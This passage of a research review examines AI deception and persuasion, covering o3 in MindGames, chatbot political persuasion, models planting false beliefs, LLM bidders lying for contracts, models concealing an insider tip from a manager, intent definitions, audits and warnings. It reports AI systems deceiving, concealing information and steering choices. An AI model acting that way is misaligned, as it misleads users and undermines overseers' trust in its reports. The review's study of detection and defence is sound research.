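| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% (43) | 34% (44) |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% (35) | 35% (62) |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% (23) | 37% (57) |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 94% (18) | 54% (48) |

The difference between o3 and people was significant only in the revealed conditions. The samples are small, and 94 percent is 17 of 18 games. Moore and colleagues also excluded 406 of the 835 games because the listener's first choice did not fit their values. The results therefore describe listeners whose choices were easier to predict than most.

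Even so, o3 clearly did better against people than against the program. It asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game in the second experiment, so it didn't do better by learning more about them. Moore and colleagues worked out that if the program had responded to the same conversations, o3 would have won 2 percent of the hidden games instead of 51 percent.

In the second experiment, the listeners never chose worse than the program would have. They made the same choice in 61 percent of games, a different but equally good one in 20 percent, and a better one in 19 percent. When two proposals tied, the program kept its original preference, whereas a person could break the tie in the persuader's favour. In the example above, one fact about A would be enough to produce a tie. Some games also had a proposal that was good for both sides, and people found it more often than the program would have.

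Across the second experiment, listeners accepted the persuader's proposal in about 44 percent of games, while the program would have accepted it in about 4 percent. Almost all of that 40-point gap comes from the 39 percent of games in which people made a different choice that was at least as good. The 51 percent therefore measures persuasion, not how often o3 got people to act against their interests.

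In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what listeners wanted. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. An argument like this can work on many people who care about safety, so the persuader doesn't have to find out which facts a particular person lacks.

If most people respond similarly to a signal, a persuader can choose the best signal by predicting how the average person would respond. Moore and colleagues gave the program different knowledge and values in each game, so no single message could work every time. People also tend to volunteer what they know and want, so the persuader doesn't have to ask.

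Information about the listener may still help. In the third experiment, o3 succeeded more than twice as often when it had access to the listener's values, but the difference was no longer significant when Moore and colleagues relaxed the exclusions.

### What personal information adds

A much larger study directly measured how much knowing the listener helps a model persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after.

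Personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The researchers tried putting the person's initial opinion and reasons in the model's instructions, training models on personalised conversations, and using personal data to select replies. None of these methods ever added more than one point.

| Change to the persuader | Extra change in opinion (points) |
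|---|---|
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Replies selected by predicted effect, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Replies selected by predicted effect, open models | 2.32 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot ran a signal search with this learned behaviour model, writing at least 12 possible replies and sending the one predicted to be most persuasive. For the open models, selecting replies this way increased persuasion about five times as much as using personal information did, so a good model of people in general helped more than details about one person. For the commercial models, the two methods produced similar gains.

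The comparison probably understates how much a chatbot gains from understanding its listener, because even the unpersonalised chatbots could read people's replies and adapt, so it measures only what extra data adds. Political arguments may also depend less on what each listener knows than does a game in which one wrong fact ruins the attempt. Ma, Guo and colleagues (*Think Thrice Before You Speak*, 2026) propose having a model infer the listener's desires and beliefs before it picks a persuasive strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that any benefit would be larger where listeners need very different messages.

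In these experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate.

### Planting beliefs by acting

Models newer than OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025, are better at planning what others will believe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to create specified beliefs in simulated characters through actions rather than conversation. The models could move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers or change an object's state. For example, a model could mislead a character about where a coffee machine is by showing it to her in the kitchen, sending her out, and then moving it to the lobby.

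Each model attempted 600 tasks, of which 440 required at least one false belief. Slater and colleagues also turned the tasks into stories and asked the models what the characters believed.

| Model | Correct about the beliefs in a story | Produced the required beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

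The figures are for the 440 tasks with false beliefs. Three of these models were much better at understanding a deception than at carrying one out, but GPT-5 was about equally good at both. It was also the only model to outperform people. All the models and people did better when every belief they had to produce was true, probably because producing a false belief also requires hiding something.

The characters obeyed every instruction and never wondered why they were sent out of the room. The model also controlled what they saw, so they had no hidden knowledge for it to discover. The task is closer to MindGames' revealed condition, in which o3 already did well, than to the hidden one. It shows progress in planning around known beliefs, but not in finding out what a listener believes.

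Small models have trouble even with simple false cues. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested 11 models that process images and text, none with more than 15 billion parameters. One agent knows which of two boxes contains a reward and has ten rounds to guide another agent towards it or away from it. It can use movement, gaze and facial expression in every round, and speech in three of them. Most of the models' movements and gazes did not point consistently to either box. One of the larger models gave consistent cues, but the other agent's choice had almost no relation to them.

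The exception was PCM-LLM, which has a separate component for representing the other agent's beliefs. Yan and colleagues scored how closely the other agent's choice of box followed the informed agent's movement and gaze, from −1 (always the opposite box) to 1 (always the indicated box). In competitive games, the score was 0.90 when PCM-LLM did not model the other agent's beliefs and −0.44 when it did.

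Yan and colleagues interpret the reversal as successful deception. But PCM-LLM's gaze still pointed mostly towards the real reward in those games, scoring 0.74 on a scale where negative values mean misdirection. If it misled the other agent, it must have done so mainly by other means, such as speech. The result supports the idea that an explicit model of the target helps, but it doesn't show how the deception worked.

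### False claims in a bidding contest

Models lie far more readily in words. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders wrote, and the auditor, who compared their claims with the profiles.

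When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of single-bid sessions and averaged 3.0 to 3.6 per session. Explicit permission to deceive raised the range to 90 to 98 percent. Ying and colleagues then let each model review a session and rewrite its own instructions once. Without any mention of deception, 90 to 98 percent of sessions now contained a false claim, and the models' win rates rose from 2–10 percent to 20–48 percent.

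Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes deception a winning strategy. But the models in their study had lied almost as often when they were losing, which suggests that something else also helped them win. GPT-5 went from 3.5 false claims per session to 3.9, while its win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent. It had also seen its opponent's bids during the review and may simply have learned to write a better proposal.

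The comparison with honesty is also unclear. Some models received guidance to become more honest when they rewrote their instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract. But with this guidance, Gemini and Kimi K2 averaged 5.3 to 5.4 on the study's measure of deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision. Ying and colleagues describe this as greater "rhetorical intensity", although by their own definition of the measure, the supposedly honest bidders made more false claims.

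The experiment shows that these models will say false things to win, but not that they plan around the client's beliefs. A bidder can exaggerate its experience to every client without considering what each one already knows, and Ying and colleagues did not vary what the client knew.

### Planned deception or error?

Counting false statements can't distinguish a lie from a mistake, or even from chance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and then denies having done so. Those cases look like deception, but the coin toss determines the denial, regardless of its effect on anyone.

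Language models have a similar source of chance. They assign a probability to each possible next word and usually pick one at random according to those probabilities, so a model can give a false answer even when the true one is more probable. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. In cases where the true answer was more probable but sampling could still select the false one, about one in five sampled answers was false.

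Measuring how far a message misleads also doesn't show whether the model planned around its listener's beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) represents the listener as someone who takes statements at face value. We can then calculate how much a false statement changes the listener's beliefs, but an honest mistake would change them just as much.

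Checking whether a model accepts its own statement can help show whether the statement was a sincere mistake. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asked models to assess, in a new conversation, their own answers that researchers had flagged as deceptive. The models gave these answers an average probability of 0.16 to 0.56 of being true, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers. If the flagged answers had been sincere mistakes, the models should have rated them about as highly as the rest. The lower ratings make ordinary error less likely, but they don't show why the models gave those answers.

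Asking a model about its earlier intentions is less reliable. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which they had chosen, their answers were spread across the options. But every run had the same text, and therefore the same internal state, at the time of the "choice", so no run could have held a different secret from the others. When he instead put a particular choice in the instructions, the models gave it about 99.9 percent of the probability. They could retain a choice they had been given, but in the first test they reported choices they had never made.

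That finding affects how much to trust the bidders' own accounts. Ying and colleagues classified the models' reflections on their strategies and found that, after unguided revision, Gemini chose to deceive in 80 percent of turns and Qwen3-Max in 60 percent. A plan written before a bid can influence the bid because the model works from that text, but an explanation written afterwards may be a plausible story about a choice made for some other reason.

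### A causal definition of intent

Intent can be defined without looking inside the machine, by considering how its behaviour would change in other circumstances. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out a definition that Ward had developed with other colleagues. An agent deceives a target about some claim if three conditions hold:

1. The agent intentionally causes the target's decision.
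2. The target believes the claim, and it is false.
3. The agent does not believe the claim.

Here, someone believes a claim when they act as they would after seeing that it was true, and would act differently after seeing that it was false. Similarly, an agent intends to cause a result when it would be content to do something else if that result were guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. An army is strong 90 percent of the time and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It can defend its position or retreat. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army, and it attacks whenever the army retreats. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

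| Weak army's action | Enemy attacks if the army retreats | Enemy is certain not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

The weak army would retreat if the enemy were certain not to attack, so it defends with the intention of preventing an attack. The enemy holds back, as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, and therefore falsely believes that the army is strong. The army does not share that belief, so all three conditions hold.

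We can apply the same test to the hiding robot. When each diversion lowers its utility by 1, the robot gets 9 by laying false tracks that send the soldier to the wrong corridor. If he were certain to search that corridor anyway, the robot could skip the tracks and get 10. So the robot lays the tracks intending to change where he searches.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the definition of intention to separate aims from side effects. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it. Similarly, a chatbot could mislead someone as a foreseeable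 side effect of giving a short answer, without intending to.

The definition of deception is broad because the agent has to intend the target's decision but not the false belief. The adversary in the two-square task could therefore count as a deceiver whenever a person wrongly thought that the favoured square gave more reward, even though its training rewarded it only for the person's choices. A salesman who never considers whether his claims are true can also meet the third condition, as can one who knows they are false, because neither believes them. This breadth may be reasonable for assigning responsibility, but meeting the definition does not show that the agent had a model of the target's beliefs.

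### Changing what the listener knows

A more direct test of such a model is to change what the listener knows and see whether the signal changes. An agent that lies to mislead has less reason to lie to someone who already knows the truth, whereas a mistaken agent should give the same answer whether or not the listener knows the truth.

Shkolnikov varied what the listener knew in a simulation where a trading system called Alpha buys shares after a private tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, later asks whether it had inside information. In one version Amy knows only what Alpha reports, and in the other she has already seen the tip. Alpha's answer doesn't affect its profits in either version. Shkolnikov measured the probability that the model assigned to the concealing answer before any word was sampled, so random sampling couldn't affect the result.

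| Model | Extra preference for concealment when Amy does not know | If "yes" admits the tip | If "no" admits the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 33 points | 59 points | 8 points |
| Qwen 3.6 | 13 points | 25 points | 1 point |

Both models were more inclined to conceal the tip when Amy didn't know about it. This is the best evidence here that a language model adjusts a false signal to its listener's beliefs. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, and for Qwen the effect almost disappeared when "no" was the honest answer.

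The result may also have a simpler explanation. Shkolnikov told the model that Amy knew by stating in the instructions that someone had told Alpha about the merger before it was public. That sentence repeats the correct answer to Amy's question, so it could have made the models more truthful even if they ignored her beliefs. A fairer comparison would mention the tip in both versions and change only whether Amy knew about it. Shkolnikov's follow-up on the wording of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

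*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a problem for any test of this kind. Changing the description of the situation may change what the model believes or lead it to play a different character, and either is hard to distinguish from a deliberate decision to mislead.

Shkolnikov's other experiments suggest that role-play had some influence. Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased Gemma's preference for concealing the tip by 12 points when concealment protected the profits, and still increased it by 3 points when concealment meant losing them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. If an agent concealed the tip only for profit, the instruction should have made it more honest when honesty was more profitable. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably pass checks on whether they had understood the payoffs.

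He also compared giving the models a reason to deceive with giving them a plan. One set of instructions told Alpha to protect its gains and warned that it would lose them if it named a private source. Another added the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis. This increased the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Both models were much more likely to follow a deceptive plan than to come up with one from the motive alone.

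## What limits the method outside the laboratory?

An agent with a good model of its target still has to find a signal, and it can seldom check every possible one. In the two-square task, someone who fixes the rewards in advance has to place 25 among 100 trials for each square. Dan and Loewenstein put the number of possible schedules at about 6 × 10⁴⁶. A computer testing a billion a second would need about 2 × 10³⁰ years. The problem is even larger for a program that reacts to the person, because it needs a response to every possible run of choices, and 100 trials allow about 10³⁰ of those.

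A deceiver that uses language has no fixed list of messages to search. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 words.

A deceiver can do well without the best signal of how its target will decide. The chatbot that Hackenburg and colleagues tested chose each message from as few as 12 candidates. If the effects of possible replies follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above it. The chatbot would need perfect predictions to gain that much. If predicted and real effects correlate at 0.4, it gains 0.65 standard deviations with 12 replies and 1.3 with 1,000. Doubling the correlation to 0.8 would also raise the gain with 12 replies to 1.3, so it would help as much as writing about 80 times as many replies.

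### From one-cent rewards to real decisions

Participants in the Choice Engineering Competition received 40 cents plus one cent for each reward they found. Those who divided their choices most evenly earned only about three cents more than the rest, so participants had little reason to guard against being steered. They also had only two options and no way to look anything up. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that RaCaS may work less well outside the laboratory, but suggest that 69.8 percent may be a lower bound on what it could achieve, because they chose several of its features arbitrarily. A better design might steer people further in this task and still do worse elsewhere.

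The two squares were equally good, so participants had no prior preference for the adversary to overcome. Suppose a push raises an indifferent person's chance of choosing an option from 50 percent to 70 percent. If the push multiplies the odds by the same amount for everyone, it would raise a 5 percent chance to only 11 percent.

The model may also fit new people badly. The adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues did worse on new participants than on the network it was trained against, even though the task was the same. A model of paid online workers choosing between squares would probably do even worse on shoppers or patients.

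Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, reviewed research on how people rely on AI advice. When mistakes are costly and there is time to think, people inspect the advice closely, so an attacker has to be subtle. Under a tight deadline, they tend to follow the advice even if the stakes are high. People who are confident in their own judgement defer less. Many people stop using the system after a few obvious errors, and the attacker can then no longer influence them. For this reason, more frequent attacks were not always more effective than a few well-timed ones in Fan and colleagues' simulations. Those simulations used simulated people, and there is little other evidence. In a list of 9,275 papers about attacks on AI systems, the researchers found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

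Research on nudges gives another reason for caution. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing what the options are worth, for instance by making organ donation the default. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large set of nudge studies. On average, nudged people differed from others by 0.43 standard deviations. After a correction for journals' preference for positive results, the estimate fell to 0.04, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0 to 0.14. Using only the most precise result from each study gave 0.11.

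The title of that article overstates its overall result, because the corrected data do little to distinguish an effect from no effect. Results also varied between studies, so some nudges may work. Trials by government nudge units point to a small but real effect. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, in which 126 such trials covering 23 million people raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed the difference mainly to selective publication and small samples, so it reflects which results get published more than any loss of effect outside the laboratory.

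RaCaS had an effect of d = 1.16, and publication bias is less of a concern for that result because the competition's organisers released the data for all the entries. Two nearly identical versions of RaCaS also scored 70.4 and 69.2 percent with separate groups of people. The estimate of 0.04 from nudge studies is not a forecast for model-based steering, because a typical nudge presents a choice in one fixed way to everyone, whereas RaCaS and the learned adversary adjusted to each person over 100 choices. But nudge studies often concern food, health or money, where people already have habits and preferences. A deceiver outside the laboratory would have to overcome those too, and the competition did not test whether adjusting the signals is enough.

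### Success against whom?

A success rate depends on the target as much as on the deceiver. Wagner and Arkin recognised that a robot may appear to deceive well only because its target is weak, and that beating another algorithm would prove little if that algorithm was weak too. To reduce the problem, they varied the seeker's sensors and made every game a one-off so that neither side could learn.

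These precautions only partly help. Every seeker still treated whatever it sensed as true. Preventing the seekers from learning kept the experiment simple but removed one of the main ways a real target becomes harder to fool.

Even when two deceivers are tested on the same target, a different target can reverse their ranking. In the three-corridor building, a robot that always lays false tracks does better against trusting soldiers than one that leaves uninformative tracks, but worse against soldiers who know the robot's policy. The language model o3 did far better in MindGames against people than against a program.

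A more demanding test would tell the target how the deceiver works, or let it practise, and then measure how much of the deceiver's success remains. In the two-square task, people could remove the adversary's advantage entirely by tossing a coin to choose a square. The adversary's 70 percent therefore measures its effect on people who suspect nothing. This is useful because many people outside the laboratory suspect nothing either, but we can't tell from it how well the adversary would do once people were familiar with its methods.

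### Checks, second sources and delays

Suppose a share v of soldiers inspect the tracks before following them and can always tell when they are false. These soldiers choose between the other two corridors, so the robot's average payoff against them is 0. If laying tracks costs 1, the value of the lie is

10(1 − v) − 1 = 9 − 10v

Leaving no tracks is worth 3.3 points to the robot, so it should lie unless more than 57 percent of soldiers check. If it also loses 20 points whenever a soldier exposes the lie, lying is worth 9 − 30v, where v is the share of soldiers who check, and the threshold falls to 19 percent. Occasional checks therefore work best against a deceiver with something to lose, such as a reputation or a licence, which a chatbot that can reappear under another name may not have.

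A second source of information changes the calculation in a less obvious way. Say the robot is on the left, its false tracks point to the centre, and the soldier thinks those tracks are three times as likely if the robot is in the centre as if it is in either of the other corridors. He also has a sensor that correctly points left. The table gives the robot's expected payoff.

| Soldier's second source | False tracks | No tracks | Gain from lying |
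|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Microphone, as convincing as the tracks (3 to 1) | −1 | −10 | 9 |
| Camera, more convincing than the tracks (9 to 1) | −11 | −10 | −1 |

With the microphone, the evidence for left and centre is equally strong, so the soldier chooses between them at random. He does better than he would without the microphone, but the robot has more reason to lie, because not lying would now reveal its position. Only the more convincing camera makes lying pointless. The second source must also be outside the deceiver's control. If the robot could make the microphone indicate the centre too, the soldier's confidence in the wrong corridor would rise from 60 to 82 percent.

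A delay helps if the truth is likely to come out in the meantime. If soldiers who wait each have a 10 percent chance per hour of learning that the tracks are false, 57 percent will know after eight hours. At that share, the robot should stop lying if it has nothing extra to lose. But waiting can also hurt the soldiers, especially if the robot can use the time to get away. False urgency is useful to a manipulative adviser because it leaves less time for checks.

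The simplest way to limit the adversary's influence in the two-square task would be to show people whether the other square would have given a reward. Dan and Loewenstein mention this full feedback as a possible extension of the competition. Participants could then see that each square had 25 rewards, and the adversary could no longer hide any of them. It could still choose their order, so full feedback might not remove its influence entirely.

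### Auditing the rewards

People who use an app usually can't see the rewards they missed, but an auditor with the app's records might detect steering from users' choices. George and colleagues propose such an audit in *Attractor Inversion*. They used a very small network to imitate people, in place of the larger ones used before. It summarizes past events in only four numbers, which makes it practical to map where the network's preferences tend to settle.

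The key measure is a fixed point, the preference at which the network would settle if the same event kept repeating. When the event was choosing one particular option and getting no reward, the fixed point was −0.24 without an adversary and +1.11 with one. If these are log odds of choosing that option, as the units suggest, the probability rose from 44 to 75 percent. After a long run of failures, someone would normally be slightly inclined to switch, but under the adversary they would mostly stay. In the task with common and rare symbols, the fixed point for withholding a response also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32.

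To audit a service, George and colleagues would fit the small network to its records, calculate this fixed point for each user, and flag values outside the normal range. That range is hard to set because, when one option is better, people may learn to stick with it through a run of failures without anyone manipulating them. The auditor therefore needs records from an honest service with similar options.

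Flags on individual users could also mislead. Suppose 100 of a service's 10,000 users are being steered, and the audit catches 64 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 559 people, of whom only about one in nine would actually be steered. A shift in the average across thousands of users would be stronger evidence if the operator steers most of them.

George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before any manipulation predicts how susceptible they are, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36 percent of people resisted, and they had started out nearly indifferent. This prediction may be less useful than it sounds, because its slope was −0.86 log-odds units of susceptibility for each unit of starting preference, which suggests that susceptibility was measured as a change in that same preference. If so, a slope of −1 would appear even if people's final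 preferences were unrelated to their initial ones. A trial on new people, with predictions made in advance, would test whether the fixed point really predicts susceptibility. Another useful test would be to train an adversary to steer people while keeping their fixed points within the normal range, as the deceptive sender in the ultimatum game learned to stay within its receiver's limits.

### Do warnings work?

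A short warning can make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their views on a political question, talked to a chatbot instructed to change those views, and rated them again. Before the conversation, some read a paragraph explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade and that such models may present only one side.

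Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 37 to 60 percent), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A warning that also revealed which side the chatbot would argue for was not detectably better than the general one.

The true protection may be somewhat larger than 48 percent. The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's initial view, and people who start with an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time even if nobody persuades them. A warning can't prevent that part of the change. On the other hand, people who have just read about manipulation may not want to admit that a chatbot changed their minds, which would make the protection look larger than it is. Trust in generative AI in general did not fall significantly, but every participant had talked to a chatbot that was trying to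 persuade them, so the experiments could not show whether warned people would also resist an honest chatbot. Orchinik and Rand also leave open whether warnings protect factual beliefs as well as political attitudes.

Warnings during the conversation may be more effective. The interface that Smith and colleagues tested reduced belief change by 78 percent. It labels each manipulative message and explains the tactic to anyone who opens the label. In a preliminary study, the 12 participants used the labels but mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic so far. Some also ignored the warnings when the chatbot's manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the manipulation subtler for the main experiment. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the chatbots, topics and measures differed.

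Both of those trials mainly measured what people believed or said they believed, whereas *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured what people chose. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten fixed points. For example, the chatbot warmly praised one hotel and described a cheaper, better-rated one in a single plain sentence. A separate program monitored the conversation, and in some conditions a cartoon dog barked when the program detected manipulation.

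| Condition | Choices that followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss reduced compliance significantly. It did not differ significantly from the warning that required a written reply, so it is unclear whether requiring a reply helped or hurt. Briefings before the conversation had no significant effect, which seems to conflict with the success of Orchinik and Rand's paragraph. But each condition had only about 30 people, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The briefings also described five tactics, whereas the paragraph told people about a possible motive.

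Participants could flag suspicious messages throughout, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one, and the successful warning did not make them flag more. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate abilities. But flagging takes effort, so someone may notice a trick and ignore the advice without reporting it.

It is also unclear how much influence the chatbot still had after the warning. It tried to steer every participant, so the trials did not measure how often people would have picked the same options anyway. If that figure is close to 50 percent, the warning removed nearly all the influence, but if it is much lower, the chatbot still had a strong effect. A deceiver would then have good reason to keep steering people, since doing so takes almost no effort. A deceiver could also fit a new model to people who have seen the warning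 and look for signals that still work on them, but the trials did not test this.

### Truth-tellers or investigators?

Defenders could also add honest AI agents to a population that contains deceivers. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, simulated 900 agents that can deceive, tell the truth, or tell the truth and investigate others. In the main simulations, a deceiver gains 0.1 from meeting a truth-teller, who loses the same amount. An investigator gains 0.15 from meeting a deceiver. A truth-teller gains 0.25 from meeting an investigator, because payoffs measure relative advantage and only the investigator spends resources on checking.

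Each strategy therefore beats one and loses to another, as in rock, paper, scissors. Agents tend to copy neighbours who are doing better, so the population cycles through the three strategies. When truth-tellers are common, deceivers spread. Investigators then exploit the deceivers, and truth-tellers in turn outperform the investigators.

Song and colleagues then made some randomly chosen agents permanent truth-tellers or investigators. They averaged 20 runs for each setting, and the table shows the number of permanent agents at which the effect on the others was largest.

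| Network | Permanent truth-tellers | Others who deceive | Permanent investigators | Others who tell the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with four neighbours each | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| A few agents with many links (scale-free) | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Adding honest agents that check nothing made the others more deceptive, because it gave deceivers a steady supply of victims. Adding investigators made the others more truthful. Song and colleagues attribute this to investigators challenging deceivers, but the payoffs suggest a second reason. Truth-tellers do well beside investigators because they benefit from the checking without lowering their own payoffs to do it. In both cases, permanently adding agents that use one strategy favours whichever strategy beats it.

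Adding permanent agents beyond the numbers in the table weakened the response, although in the scale-free network it rose to a second, lower peak as more were added. A defender who knew only that investigators help could therefore add too many.

The simulation also included a penalty for exposed deceivers, but it did not make truth-telling stable. This may be because the published formula multiplies the deceiver's loss by 1 − ε, where ε is the size of the penalty, so a larger penalty makes the loss smaller. With the main settings, a penalty of 0.8 reduces the loss from 0.15 to 0.03. This does not affect the results in the table, which come from runs without a penalty.

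The simulated investigators never make mistakes, but real ones would miss some lies and accuse some honest agents. Song and colleagues also did not test human participants or investigators placed at the best-connected points. Varying the investigators' accuracy might be the most useful next test, since an investigator that often fails to catch deceivers still spends resources on every check.

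## When, if ever, is such deception permissible?

Most defences against deception assume, usually rightly, that the target would be better off without it. But few people would blame a rescuer who lies to get someone out of a burning building. Such cases are easier to judge if we separate two wrongs that a model-based deceiver might commit: giving someone a false belief, and exploiting how a person makes decisions by choosing signals only for the decision they will produce.

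### Two wrongs and four cases

Suppose a shop's program sells insurance against leaking washing machines. The insurance is poor value, because only 2 percent of machines leak in a year. The program can send everyone the same message, or use a model of each customer to choose what to send and when.

| | Same message for everyone | Message picked for each customer |
|---|---|---|
| True | Everyone reads that 2 percent of machines leak | A customer whose kitchen once flooded gets the figure late at night with a photograph of a flood, because the model predicts that she will then buy |
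| False | Everyone reads that 20 percent leak | Each customer reads the highest figure that the model predicts he will believe |

The true message to everyone involves neither wrong. The false message to everyone causes a false belief, but it exploits people's decision-making only in the crude sense that people tend to believe figures. The late-night photograph involves only the second wrong, provided the customer still believes the risk is 2 percent and buys because she is frightened. If the photograph makes her think leaks are common, she also has a false belief, and the program is paltering.

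A lie chosen for each individual combines both wrongs and is also harder to expose. Rivals and regulators can check a false figure that a shop advertises to everyone, but they have no single figure to check when the shop shows each customer a different one.

Tailoring a message isn't wrong in itself. A doctor may explain an operation to one patient with a drawing and to another with statistics, so that both understand it. But a signal search takes no account of whether the target understands. The shop could use the same customer models without manipulating anyone if it scored messages by how accurately customers estimated the risk after reading them.

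Influencing people by modelling their decisions can also work in their favour. Li and Yin altered explanations to make decisions more accurate, and Dezfouli and colleagues trained a trustee to even out the players' earnings. Anyone who objects to such influence in itself therefore needs a reason other than bad results.

### Autonomy, harm, trust and consent

One argument against such deception is based on respect for autonomy. It has two premises: people are entitled to make their own decisions based on their own view of the facts, and someone who controls that view to get a particular decision has in effect made it for them. If both are true, the deceiver wrongs the target even if the target ends up better off. In *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin notes that lying is fundamentally wrong under Kant's theory, and asks whether people have a right to honesty from robots.

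In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher mentions the familiar counterexample of someone who lies to the Nazi authorities about the Jews hiding in the basement. Most people regard that liar as a hero. A defender of autonomy can reply that nobody is entitled to accurate information for the purpose of murder. This seems right, but the entitlement then depends on what the target intends to do, so the deceiver has to judge that intent before deciding whether to lie.

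Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, judge deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, regardless of intent. They give the example of toy dolls, which care homes use in therapy. Some people with dementia believe the dolls are real babies, try to feed them, and even give up their own beds to them. The toymakers never intended this, but Sharkey and Sharkey still call it deception because the person has a false belief. In their view, whether it is wrong depends on whether it comforts or harms the person.

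They contrast this view with that of Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who hold that deception by robots is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate people for its own interests. Suppose a company sincerely builds a robot to comfort lonely people, and families visit less because they think the robot provides enough companionship. On Sorell and Draper's view, the company has done nothing wrong. Sharkey and Sharkey would count the lost visits against the company, which seems fairer to the people who now have fewer visitors.

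Judging deception by its effects is also difficult. Sharkey and Sharkey admit that some of the risks they describe, such as those to children who grow up with robot companions, are speculative because testing them experimentally would be unethical. A model of a customer may predict perfectly that she will buy insurance but contain no information about whether buying it is good for her. A deceiver who claims to act for the target's benefit therefore needs a second model, of what benefits the target, and has to test it separately.

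Deception can also harm people who never meet the deceiver, by making them distrust honest signals. Suppose rescue robots encounter 900 calm people and 100 panicking ones. All the calm people follow a true instruction, and so do 40 of the panicking ones. Lying to the panicking people raises the 40 to 80. But if it becomes known that rescue robots lie, some calm people will stop believing them. Once more than 40 of the 900 (4.4 percent) ignore true instructions, fewer people cooperate than if the robots had always told the truth. A secret lie would avoid this, but robots that run the same program will tell the same lie in every building, so it is unlikely to stay secret.

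Consent removes much of the objection to deception. Poker players agree to bluffing when they sit down, and they can leave. Shim and Arkin point to feints in sport, and to experiments in which people became more engaged in a game when a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors or misreported the results as referee. The referee's deception is harder to justify than a feint, because players accept that opponents will mislead them but expect the referee to report the real score. Enjoying the game doesn't mean they agreed to the lie. Similarly, someone who accepts an app's terms for "personalised content" has not agreed to false explanations.

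### Whose purpose does the lie serve?

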